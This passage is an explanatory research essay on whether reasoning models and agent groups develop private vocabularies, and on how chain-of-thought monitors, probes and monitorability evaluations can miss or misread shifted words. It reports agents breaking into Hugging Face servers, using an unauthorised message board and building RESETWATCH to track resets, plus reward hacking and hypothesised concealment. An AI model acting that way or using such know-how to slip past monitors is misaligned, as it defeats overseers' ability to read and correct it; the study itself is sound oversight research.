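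On a scale where higher scores mean less legible text, R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 averaged 4.30, and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 3.78. Their reasoning often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, yet their final answers were coherent. Claude models were notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legibly, and legibility fell as questions got harder. If that holds generally, a model's reasoning will be hardest to read on difficult problems, where people most need to read it.

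Jose then cut off chains of thought where they crossed a threshold of illegibility and had the models answer from the remaining text. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible text helped the models answer.

A second experiment complicates this. If illegible text helps, the less legible attempts at a question should succeed more often. Jose generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. On many individual questions, the more legible attempts did either better or worse than the others, but some of these differences would arise by chance. The overall result suggests that the models did not need illegible text to solve these questions. They might still depend on it within a particular attempt, as someone who has taken notes in a private shorthand needs those notes to finish the job, even though ordinary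 notes would have served as well.

### A badly configured server

The scores for R1 were unreliable. Many companies host open models like R1, and a faulty setup can make a model produce what the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist calls "token soup", text that looks almost as if it were picked at random from the vocabulary. One of Jose's examples from R1 begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts". In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran the experiment with Jose's code and changed only the hosting company.

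On the new host, the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No chain of thought scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of the originals had scored 7 or more. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8% overall and from 78% to 48% on questions where the original reasoning had averaged 7 or more. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts ran the same compressed version of the model, so compression would not explain the difference.

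Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper does not support some of its claims. He added that GPT-4o sometimes gave high scores to reasoning that was hard to follow but legible. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* likewise describes the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge.

The faulty host could also explain part of the link between illegibility and difficulty, because harder questions take longer to reason through, which gives a broken setup more chances to derail the model. Length also mattered in another test, where a researcher gave QwQ complete chains of thought to answer from. More illegible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after the researcher controlled for length.

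Jose still thinks the illegible text may have been somewhat useful. A model might do better with such text than with no further reasoning, even if readable reasoning would have helped it more. The rerun compared illegible with readable reasoning, and nostalgebraist acknowledged that it did not test what happens if the model stops reasoning when the gibberish starts. Jose's cutting experiment did test this, but it cannot show why accuracy fell.

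### Why deletion can mislead

Cutting a chain of thought short removes everything after the cut, including any readable steps, and forces the model to answer early. Removing only the odd words avoids both problems, but accuracy can still fall even if those words meant nothing, because the model may do worse on unfamiliar text, as in the invented "lantern" case. In a comment on 1a3orn's typology, Jose grants that this effect is hard to separate from a real loss of information.

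Deleting reasoning can also seem harmless when the words did matter, because a model that can write before answering can redo the missing work. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave three models their own finished reasoning with parts removed, masked or shuffled. The models could either write freely before answering or had to answer immediately by completing the sentence "Thus, the answer is". With its reasoning removed entirely, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of the problems from a mathematics competition when it could write freely, but none when it had to answer immediately.

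Forcing an immediate answer prevents this, but a finished chain of thought usually already contains the answer. When the models had to answer at once, shuffling the lines of their reasoning lowered accuracy in the competition by less than half a percentage point. Masking every letter raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while masking the digits reduced it to zero. Order mattered more for programming, where shuffling the lines reduced one model's accuracy from 56% to 46%.

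These results show how little text a model needs to find an answer it has already worked out, but they do not show that the words were useless while it was working. In the invented rail example, the model writes "The route is tidy. Arrive 14:10." If researchers delete "tidy" afterwards, the model can still copy the arrival time. To test whether the word helped, they need to delete it as soon as the model writes it, before the time appears, and let the model continue from there. The model may then make up for the missing word by checking the connections again, so researchers should record how much more it writes as well as whether the answer changes.

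A useful control is to delete the same number of ordinary words from a similar place. If performance drops just as much, the drop is not evidence that the strange words play a special role.

### What each explanation predicts

1a3orn sorts the possible causes of strange text by whether the text is useful and whether it amounts to thought. Text can be useful without being thought, just as going for a walk may help someone solve a problem without being part of the solution. Most speculation concerns text that is useful and also amounts to thought, but 1a3orn argues that the other combinations deserve more attention.

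- **Compression.** The model packs more information into fewer tokens because doing so helps it get the right answer.
- **A changed dialect.** Words drift as they do in an isolated community, and the new usage is no better than the old.
- **An accidental habit.** Training reinforces useless words because they happened to appear in successful attempts.
- **Clearing the context.** Filler puts some distance between the model and a line of reasoning in which it was stuck.
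- **Breakdown.** Two learned habits interfere with each other, or the model falls into a loop.

The table shows what should happen to accuracy if researchers change the odd words partway through and let the model continue. The predictions for deleting the words come from 1a3orn for three of the explanations, which are compression, accidental habits and clearing the context. The other predictions follow from how each explanation works.

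| Explanation | Delete | Paraphrase correctly | Shuffle | Substitute unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Large loss | Little loss, but longer text | Loss if order matters | Large loss |
| Changed dialect | Large loss | Little loss, similar length | Loss if order matters | Large loss |
| Accidental habit | Little or no loss | Nothing to paraphrase | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |
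| Clearing the context | Some loss | Nothing to paraphrase | Little or no loss | Little loss if the length is the same |
| Breakdown | No loss, perhaps a gain | Nothing to paraphrase | No loss | No loss |

Discouraging the odd words during training is a better test than deleting them, because deletion alone can't distinguish compression from a changed dialect. Discouraging them should make the model less accurate or make it use more tokens only if the words were a compressed code.

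Researchers who substitute words have to choose the right unit to replace. In one set of o3 transcripts, "marinade" appeared 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Replacing "marinade" alone might show nothing if the model treats the whole phrase as one item, just as "kith" in "kith and kin" has no separate use for most English speakers.

Real cases may not fit into a single row. Jose suspects that odd words begin as accidental habits and then become mildly useful, because each extra token gives the model another pass to compute. Removing them would lower performance slightly, as it would if they cleared the context. A habit can also grow long after training begins. Another comment on 1a3orn's post quotes Meta's report on a coding model. Gibberish usually earned that model lower rewards and became rarer at first, but it could increase later once some attempts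 containing it had succeeded.

The remaining explanation in the typology is deliberate concealment. If a model used odd words to hide its reasoning, they should be more common in alignment tests, where a human is likely to be reading. But 1a3orn points out that "marinade" was about 8,300 times as common in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary text, and about 6,900 times as common in its reasoning during alignment tests.

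### Blocking odd words while the model writes

Researchers can avoid leaving a gap in the text by preventing the model from writing the odd words. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* did this with a preview version of QwQ, which often switches into English when a question is in Chinese. At each step, the software excluded all tokens from the unwanted language, so the model had to continue without them.

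Restricting the model to Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, but raised it on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict whether a given language switch would help. Using it to guide the switching raised accuracy by 2.92 points, which suggests that the model's own switching was useful on average but poorly controlled. By contrast, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy.

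Some language switches seem to be a simple form of compression, where the substituted word is useful but has no private meaning. The English word "undefined" is a single token with a precise mathematical sense, while the two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each, and one can also mean "meaningless".

Blocking also has a weakness, because it makes the model use its second choice of word. To measure this effect, researchers could block ordinary words that are equally common. Outsiders can't run either test on o3, since OpenAI does not let users change the probabilities of individual tokens in its reasoning models. They also can't use OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b instead, because Schoen and others did not find the strange vocabulary there.

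### Asking o3 what its words mean

Some people have asked o3 about its vocabulary. nostalgebraist gave it the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" and told it to think until it had worked out what the words meant. o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle, counting letters, shifting them as in a simple cipher and looking for a message in the initials of synonyms. Partway through, it began to produce the same vocabulary itself, repeated one 14-word sequence 14 times, added "(lol)" and resumed trying ciphers. Its output never mentioned that it had been writing in the style it was trying to explain.

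Another forum user put some of o3's own odd words, such as "disclaim" and "marinade", into a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 ignored them. When the user replaced them with random words such as "glitch" and "quantum", o3 remarked that they were odd. This would make sense if o3 treated its own odd words as padding. But when someone else tried the random words, o3 only mentioned in passing wanting "a more glitchy feel", and it also commented briefly on near-synonyms of its odd words. These were single attempts, and users see only summaries of o3's reasoning, which may leave out any discussion of the words.

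o3 could use the words meaningfully without being able to explain them, because using a distinction and describing it are separate abilities. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball" without being able to state the rule. A bare list of words also omits the sentences in which o3 normally uses them. Schoen adds that o3 handles a user's message and its own reasoning as separate channels, so it may not recognise in one a word that it uses in the other. nostalgebraist replies that the loops appeared in the reasoning itself, right next to the attempts to explain the words, and that o3 still missed the connection.

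A successful explanation would not have proved much either, since models sometimes make explanations up. Asking a model can suggest a meaning, but testing that meaning requires replacing the word and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

### Is meaning shift the default?

In early 2026, Schoen argued at length with 1a3orn and nostalgebraist about what o3 shows. Schoen thinks words drift in meaning when training rewards only outcomes, unless developers do something to prevent it. His main evidence is that words like "watchers" had already changed meaning in o3 before any safety training. He compares o3's reasoning at that stage to hurried personal notes, in a shorthand that has evolved until nobody else can read it, and does not claim that models invent an alien language from nothing.

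On this view, some models reason readably because training pushed them towards it. DeepSeek, for example, deliberately made R1's reasoning easier to read than R1-Zero's. Schoen suspects that Claude models' training had a similar effect, whether or not Anthropic intended it.

1a3orn and nostalgebraist think o3 is an outlier. According to nostalgebraist, reasoning models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other developers reason in much more ordinary English, even though some are more capable than o3. If strong reasoning naturally produced o3's vocabulary, more capable models should use more of it. 1a3orn attributes the oddities to bugs or a poor training setup, and suggests that later OpenAI models resemble o3 because they learned partly from its reasoning. nostalgebraist suspects that legibility depends on messy details, such as the kind of reasoning a model can already write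 when reinforcement learning begins.

1a3orn also examined apparent shorthand in a DeepSeek model, V3.2. On puzzles about events named after animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each abbreviation takes two tokens, while each full word takes one. When 1a3orn restored the full words in a 92-token passage, the passage shrank to 89 tokens. Training for brevity should not produce a code that takes more tokens than English, but imitating people's scribbled notes would. Some Chinese phrases also contained a wrong character with the right pronunciation, a common mistake among people who type Chinese phonetically.

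This is good evidence that strange-looking text can come from human habits. But it doesn't address Schoen's main claim, which is about familiar words with new meanings. A model could learn its abbreviations from human notes and still use "watchers" with its own meaning.

Schoen found that the strangest passages in o3, loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", were much rarer in versions of the model from before its safety training. He had expected outcome-based training to be the cause, but now holds the later safety training largely responsible, because it trained the model directly on chains of thought. The loops are therefore poor evidence that rewarding outcomes makes language drift. They also count against the assumption that training on the chain of thought always makes it more readable, since it seems to have made o3's less readable.

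nostalgebraist's main complaint is about method. If an illegible model counts as evidence of drift, and a legible one merely shows that its developer must have applied some hidden pressure, then no observation of any model could count against Schoen's view. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from a list of released models. However, hidden pressure does occur. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

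OpenAI made a similar mistake by letting graders see the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI found no clear effect on the rewards or on its measure of monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged a substantial effect unlikely, but noted that pressure too weak for these tests to detect could still add up over a very large training run.

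Training can also push reasoning towards legibility indirectly. Rewarding clear replies may make the reasoning clearer too, and a new model may pick up the style of an older model's chains of thought. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which released models developers pushed towards legibility and which they left alone. Even if outsiders know that a grader saw the reasoning, they cannot tell from that what it rewarded.

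The two sides agree on more than the tone of their argument suggests. Both think the repetitive loops are of little or no use to the model, and Schoen is equally certain that some of the odd words are useful. 1a3orn accepts that a model may give a word like "watchers" a more specialised sense, but considers this jargon, far from a new language. They still disagree about whether such shifts happen by default and how far they go.

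Claude Mythos 5, which came out two months after nostalgebraist's rerun, makes o3 look less like a lone exception, although the notation in its system card was mostly decodable shorthand. The evidence shows that word meanings can shift in at least one leading model, but not yet that they do so by default.

### An experiment that could separate the views

A developer could train copies of one base model on the same tasks, with rewards that depend only on the final answer and graders that never see the chain of thought. Some copies would first learn to reason from clear, carefully edited examples, and others would go straight into reinforcement learning. A further set would also receive a small, known reward for readable reasoning. Some of the tasks should be new to the base model, because *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* found drift specifically on those.

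Schoen's view predicts that words will change meaning in the copies trained without a reward for readability, even those that started from clear examples. If nostalgebraist is right that the starting point matters, meanings should stay mostly stable in the copies that started from clear examples, and the other copies should vary more. Both sides would have to state in advance how large a shift would count, so that nobody could explain away the result afterwards.

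Researchers would pick out, at regular intervals, words that the model had begun to use in new circumstances, rather than score overall illegibility. They would then run the replacement test suggested for "watchers", pausing the reasoning just after each word and swapping in either its ordinary meaning or its suspected new one before letting the model continue. Many shifted words would be strong evidence that drift is the default if they appeared in more than one base model, after a clear start and with no pressure on the chain of thought.

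## Observations of agent groups: expressions that acquire a shared meaning

When models exchange messages, several of them can come to use a word in the same new sense, and someone who reads the messages later may miss the new meaning. Several examples come from simulated towns where agents (models that act over many steps and use tools) talked to each other for more than two weeks. Many of these agents ran on copies of the same model, so they might have used the same phrases even without talking to each other.

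### Codes that trained agents invented

In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel trained simple networks that started with no language. The networks could send each other abstract symbols and earned rewards for reaching their goals. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* recounts that this was enough for them to invent a compositional code, in which the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts. For example, one symbol might stand for an action and another for its target. The networks in Lazaridou and colleagues' referential games already knew human words, and the rewards changed what some of those words meant.

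Facebook's negotiation bots also started from human language. In 2017, the company's researchers trained pairs of bots to bargain over a set of items. The training did not reward grammatical English, and when both bots learned from each other, their messages turned into repetitive strings. The researchers then kept one bot in each pair fixed, using a model trained on human dialogue, according to Baronchelli (2026) in *Neuralese in plain English*.

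Some early reports described this fix accurately. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) explained that the researchers wanted the bots to use human language because the bots would eventually talk to Facebook users. But the episode became a story about Facebook hurriedly shutting down an AI because it feared the AI's secret language. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) points out that the researchers changed the training setup and that nobody shut anything down in a panic.

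It was also premature to call the strings a language, because they might have been nonsense that training never penalised. If repeating a word stood for a number of items, for example, changing the number of repetitions should have changed the other bot's offer.

### The naming game

Language models already know many words, so a group of them can form conventions without further training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in 2025 with a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a "name" from a set supplied by the experimenters. HotHardware's *AI Agents Are Developing Their Own Communications And Bias Without Humans* reports that agents earned a reward if their choices matched, and received a penalty and saw each other's choice if they did not. The agents had limited memory and did not know that they belonged to a larger group. Quadir's *Groups AI agents spontaneously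 form own social norms without human help* reports that populations of at least 24 agents still settled on shared names through interaction alone.

Interactions between pairs of agents can produce a convention for the whole group. If 60% of agents use name A and 40% use name B, a user of A matches a random partner about 60% of the time and a user of B about 40%. Users of B fail more often, so they have more reason to switch, which increases A's lead.

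The groups also developed collective biases that the researchers could not trace to any individual agent. In an invented example, agents choose A and B equally often at first, but after a mismatch, users of B switch to A 60% of the time and users of A switch to B 40% of the time. Each mismatch adds an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 users of A. The group will usually end up with A, although asking each agent for its first choice would reveal no preference.

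A large enough committed minority, whose members always used the same name whatever their partners did, could also get the whole population to switch from an established convention to that name.

The experimenters supplied the names, so the agents could agree on a label but had no new distinction to express with it. Baronchelli's later experiments come closer to a private concept. Groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen models labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour.

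In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time in the last 20 rounds. Agents from different groups did so only 16% of the time, even after the researchers matched the groups' objects to make their vocabularies as similar as possible. Qwen's general tendency to use colour words can't explain this difference, because all the groups would have shared that tendency.

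Anyone who took "red" in its ordinary sense would look for a colour that was not there. This is good evidence that a group can give an ordinary word a local meaning that nobody assigned. But the meaning is very simple, and someone with the transcripts and a record of which object each message concerned could write a six-entry glossary. Even within a group, two agents still chose different words 37% of the time.

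### Emergence World

In September 2026, The Guardian reported that agents in simulated towns had developed their own vocabulary. The towns are part of a platform run by Emergence, a New York AI company. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform. Each town has more than 40 locations, and its agents can use over 120 tools, propose rules and vote on them. Agents keep a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships, so a phrase can outlast the conversation in which it first appeared.

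The language findings come from the platform's second season. SmarterArticles reports that the season ran for sixteen days, with eighty agents in eight worlds. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth mixed them. The agents had a central bank and a reputation system, which gave them many reasons to talk about trust.

The best-known phrase is "the ledger remembers", which agents running on models from the French company Mistral used to warn that an agent's past behaviour affects how others will judge it. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports more than 5,000 uses. If the ten agents in the Mistral world produced all of them, each used the phrase about 31 times a day on average. The table compares this and other reported expressions with the closest ordinary usage.

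| Expression | Agents | Reported meaning | Closest ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger remembers | Mistral | Past behaviour will affect later judgements | "The streets won't forget" |
| Cold read | Mixed world | A check by someone with no stake in the result | Reading a script without preparation |
| Name-first | Claude | Taking responsibility by putting your name to a claim | Signing a statement |
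| Clean null | OpenAI | A verified absence of any signal, treated as evidence | A null result in science |
| Forge-smith | DeepSeek | An agent that makes tools for others | A blacksmith |

Whole messages could be much harder to follow than these expressions. According to SmarterArticles, the share of messages that human reviewers could not follow in the first days reached roughly 55% for Gemini agents, 50% for OpenAI agents, more than 40% for Claude agents and 20% for DeepSeek agents. Mistral agents, which produced the most widely quoted phrase, remained broadly legible. These figures measure how hard the messages were to follow, which can have many causes besides shared meanings. Emergence has not yet released the full transcripts, so outsiders can't check the counts or the reported meanings.

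Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, compared the agents' writing to James Joyce's difficult novel *Finnegans Wake* and the work of the Irish writer Flann O'Brien. He described it as a mixture of poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor. People write in all three ways, and his comparison suggests an odd literary style more than an undecipherable code.

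In a follow-up in *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION*, Thorne (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate five of the odd sentences. One, written by a Claude agent, was "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." ChatGPT worked out that three people had reviewed a document and made it more accurate. But it didn't understand "cold", which seems to have meant in that setting that the reviewers were independent. Someone who already knew the term "cold read" would probably have understood it.

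A DeepSeek agent's sentence combined "demurrage" with "oral memory". ChatGPT interpreted demurrage as a charge for delay, its usual meaning in shipping, but the agents reportedly used it for a tax on idle wealth. Economists already use the word in that sense, so the agents had not invented a meaning, and it would have been easier to guess with the knowledge that the town had a central bank. ChatGPT also wrote that it could not identify the "Article 5" in another sentence without context. The agents had a constitution, and the phrase probably refers to an article in it.

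Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, concluded that observability is not the same as understandability. The platform logs every action, message, vote and diary entry, yet reviewers could not follow many of the messages. But the missing context is often in the same logs, and a reader may understand a message after reading the constitution or a few earlier conversations. We therefore can't tell from the reviewers' first impressions how much would stay obscure.

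### Does "the ledger remembers" pass the three tests?

The phrase may pass the test of consistent use, but a count of 5,000 isn't enough to show this. People say "have a nice day" thousands of times without meaning anything specific. Researchers would need to show that agents used the phrase mainly when someone had broken a promise or was about to, and that an observer could predict new uses. SmarterArticles compares the phrase to a stamp, which suggests that some agents may have added it out of habit.

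No published evidence shows that the phrase changed what the agents did. Their town had a reputation system, so they had good reason to behave carefully whether or not anyone mentioned the ledger.

The expression fails the test of having a meaning that people cannot work out from ordinary usage. Most English speakers would guess that a ledger that remembers is a record someone may consult later, which is almost exactly the reported meaning.

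"Clean null" is a more promising candidate. Baronchelli, whose team also studied these towns, reports that one agent made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a tool for grading claims, which gave the expression a fixed role in a program that other agents could use. Readers who know what a null result is will understand the general idea, and they can inspect the tool to learn what it counted as a proper test. Agents in the towns that Baronchelli's team studied built 50 such tools, and 29 of these were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents.

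### What a control run would need

Agents might share a phrase because they learned it from each other or because they run on the same model. To find out which, researchers could put each Mistral agent in a town where all the other characters follow a script that never contains "the ledger remembers". If the agents still wrote the phrase, it would probably come from the model.

Repeating the original town several times would also help, because an arbitrary convention should differ between runs, as the colour words did, while a habit should return each time. This comparison isn't enough by itself, since a convention that arises from interaction can also recur in separate groups because of a collective bias, as the naming game shows. Akkil and colleagues' platform normally receives live weather and news, but researchers can turn these off to give every run the same conditions.

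The mixed world, which included agents from different models, offers a rough comparison. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, summarises a Northeastern University news report as finding less slang there. Much of the slang may have come from habits that copies of one model share, and different models may also find it harder to agree on new terms. The mixed world still had some shared vocabulary, since "cold read" appeared 1,472 times.

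Even a phrase that agents learn from each other may have no agreed meaning. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki, such as "Sector61ScoutJan12". The names contained 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. The study describes each new piece with a simple rule:

- with probability 1 − ε, copy a piece from one of the last thirty names
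- with probability ε, invent a new piece

If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. Only 6% of the name pieces were new when they appeared. The same model describes how first names come in and out of fashion among people. The model does not depend on what "Scout" means, so a phrase could spread through a town in the same way without anyone agreeing on its meaning.

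Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, tested whether meanings settle as words spread. They studied eight weeks of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One invented word there, "crustafarian", which refers to followers of a religion that agents founded on the site, spread to more than 521 agents. The researchers represented each word in each week by a list of numbers *v*ₜ, based on the words that appeared around it, and measured its movement from one week to the next:

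*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*v*ₜ, *v*ₜ₊₁)

The average was 0.226 on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit, a human forum. A word's nearest neighbours also changed more from week to week on Moltbook. Lin and colleagues conclude that a word can spread widely among agents without its meaning becoming stable. They suggest that this happens because conversations on the site do not update the underlying models.

The study also tested whether a word's movement in one period predicted its movement in the next, as it might if a community builds on its earlier conventions. The correlation was 0.313 on Reddit and about 0.17 to 0.19 on Moltbook and another AI platform. To check whether the gap arose because Moltbook was new, the study examined the first eight weeks of a human programming forum. The forum's correlation was statistically significant, unlike Moltbook's, but at 0.082 it was lower than the figures for the AI platforms,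 so the comparison does little to rule out the site's age as an explanation.

Moltbook also differs from Emergence World, where diaries and other records could help agents keep a meaning stable. The measure tracks which words appear near a given word, and these can change with the topic even when the word's meaning does not.

Researchers could test whether the ledger phrase had a shared meaning by altering messages before delivering them. Some agents would receive the original phrase, others a plain warning that their actions are on record, and others an unrelated slogan of the same length. If the phrase and the plain warning made agents equally careful and the slogan had no effect, the phrase would be functioning as ordinary English. If only the original phrase made agents more careful, it might mean something that the plain warning didn't capture.

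### Conventions that save time

The agents in Emergence World could write at length, but agents have a clearer reason to use shorthand when time is short. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying this in repeatable experiments. In one scenario, a stranger has to describe a sick alien's symptoms to a distant doctor, and the alien gets worse the longer they take to communicate. Researchers can also use the platform to test whether new agents can learn an existing group's language. If they can learn it only by taking part, not by reading, an outside monitor would find it much harder to follow.

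Developers can also train models to form conventions, as Vaduguru and colleagues did in 2026 using preferences between different replies in long dialogues. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* notes that Vaduguru and colleagues aimed for efficient communication with people, so their method could not produce arbitrary drift. Each convention works only if the human partner understands it, though someone who reads the conversation later might not.

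### Workplace jargon

Most of the Emergence expressions resemble workplace jargon. Hospital staff and programmers use ordinary words in special senses, and newcomers learn them by seeing when colleagues use them and what happens next. It seems a newcomer could learn "cold read" the same way, by noticing that it always involves a reviewer with no stake in the result. SmarterArticles similarly argues that the strange sentences are compressed and that readers can recover the meanings of their parts.

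However, someone who reads a log afterwards can't interrupt to ask what a word means, as a newcomer at work can, or count on another agent having asked. Lin and colleagues cite research that found Moltbook agents almost never clarified or corrected themselves when challenged. Logs can also contain more conversation than any new employee has to catch up on. The second season of Emergence World involved more than 850,000 calls to models, or about 660 per agent per day.

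Investigators faced a similar task after OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. Baronchelli notes that the agents used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions, and that one agent built a system called RESETWATCH to record when their environment was reset. The meanings of these names are fairly easy to guess, but investigators had to compare the names with the agents' actions to know what each one did in practice.

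The roughly 1,300 chains of thought that METR examined in that investigation were important evidence. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN report, quotes Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, as worrying that future investigators might find "just … numbers everywhere".

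## Tests of oversight: what readers, monitors and translators can recover

Painter worried about logs that nobody can read, but investigators can also misread logs that seem readable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that a lack of chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation". Such records help investigators only if they understand the words in them.

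### Three ways to reach a wrong conclusion

A private concept could mislead a person, an automated monitor or a tool that reads activations.

In the invented rail example, the model writes "tidy" only when every connection is long enough. Suppose an inspector who doesn't know this wants to check whether the model gives passengers enough time to change trains. The inspector reads "The route is tidy", takes this to mean that there are few changes, finds no reason in the sentence to look further, and wrongly concludes that the model never considered the connection times.

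People can't read every transcript, so developers often use another language model as a monitor. The monitor also learned English from human writing, so it will probably take "tidy" in its ordinary sense. Adding more monitors may not help, because they may all misread the word in the same way. Three monitors that each miss 10% of problems would all miss the same problem only 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if the errors all came from the same misreading.

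A probe is a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. Researchers label examples of the thing they want to detect and train the probe to estimate its probability from the activations *h*:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe learns whatever best separates the labelled examples, which may not be what the label describes.

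Suppose a model distinguishes situations by whether anything will check its work, as o3 possibly does, and researchers want a probe for "this is a test". They collect 500 transcripts of tests, all of them checked, and 500 of real use, of which 50 were checked. A probe that detects checking will label 950 of the 1,000 transcripts correctly. The researchers may think they have a good test detector, but it will give the wrong answer whenever someone monitors the model's ordinary work. Researchers also can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought of, so they won't train a probe to find it.

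Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in models. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked a text's sentiment reasonably well and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the model's version of sentiment its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has discovered yet.

Probes can still work well for behaviour that people have already identified. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal when a model reward hacks, meaning that it gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal with little enough compute to run at scale. Such a probe can be useful even if the model's concept of cheating doesn't exactly match ours, as long as the two overlap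 in the cases that matter.

### Why a familiar word can be worse than gibberish

A reader who sees gibberish knows that something is missing. They can send the transcript to a specialist, or a developer can refuse to let the model act on it. But when a model uses a familiar word with a shifted meaning, the reader may confidently misunderstand it.

A common penalty for a wrong belief is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that someone gave to the truth. Suppose the model did consider the connection times, but the inspector initially gives this a probability of 0.5. Gibberish leaves this belief unchanged, so the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If "tidy" makes the inspector 95% sure that the model did not consider them, the penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, so the inspector ends up worse off than with gibberish.

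Shifted words are also harder to find, as the manual search for o3's "watchers" showed. An automatic score for illegibility would easily catch the rows of skulls in Mythos 5's card puzzle, but it would probably not flag "Redwood".

However, gibberish can obscure an entire argument, whereas a word whose meaning has shifted usually leaves the rest of the sentence readable. The reader may notice the misunderstanding from the surrounding text or from the model's actions. For example, if the model keeps choosing routes with comfortable connections, the inspector may wonder how it does so without considering the times. Nobody has measured how often shifted words lead people to wrong conclusions about something important, so the comparison rests on a few examples and on how readers are likely to respond.

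### How researchers measure monitorability

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, which is easier to test. OpenAI built 13 evaluations with a total of 24 environments, and each evaluation follows one of three designs.

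| Design | What researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the task, such as adding a hint | Whether the change explains the model's behaviour |
| Process | Choose a problem with few possible solutions, which experts list | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome | Choose a task where they can reliably check for a property such as cheating | Whether the model's output has that property |

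OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called G-mean², which multiplies two rates:

G-mean² = (share of real cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest attempts scores 0.72. One that flags every attempt as cheating scores zero because it clears none of the honest ones.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Larger monitors generally did better, and reasoning for longer helped them too, especially when they could read the chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that most leading reasoning models of the time were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning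 about pleasing the user.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little, which is some evidence that this training does not steadily make reasoning more opaque. But two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI warns that much longer training could have a different effect.

In another experiment, OpenAI trained a family of models that differed a hundredfold in the computation used for their initial training. A smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model would require more computation and slightly reduce capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Since OpenAI trained each model only once, some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

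These scores limit how much private vocabulary could have mattered for the properties OpenAI tested. If all of a model's words had changed meaning, a monitor reading ordinary English could hardly have predicted its behaviour so well. But a monitor could score well at detecting cheating and still misunderstand words unrelated to cheating. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have left something out, written unclearly or used a word in an unfamiliar sense.

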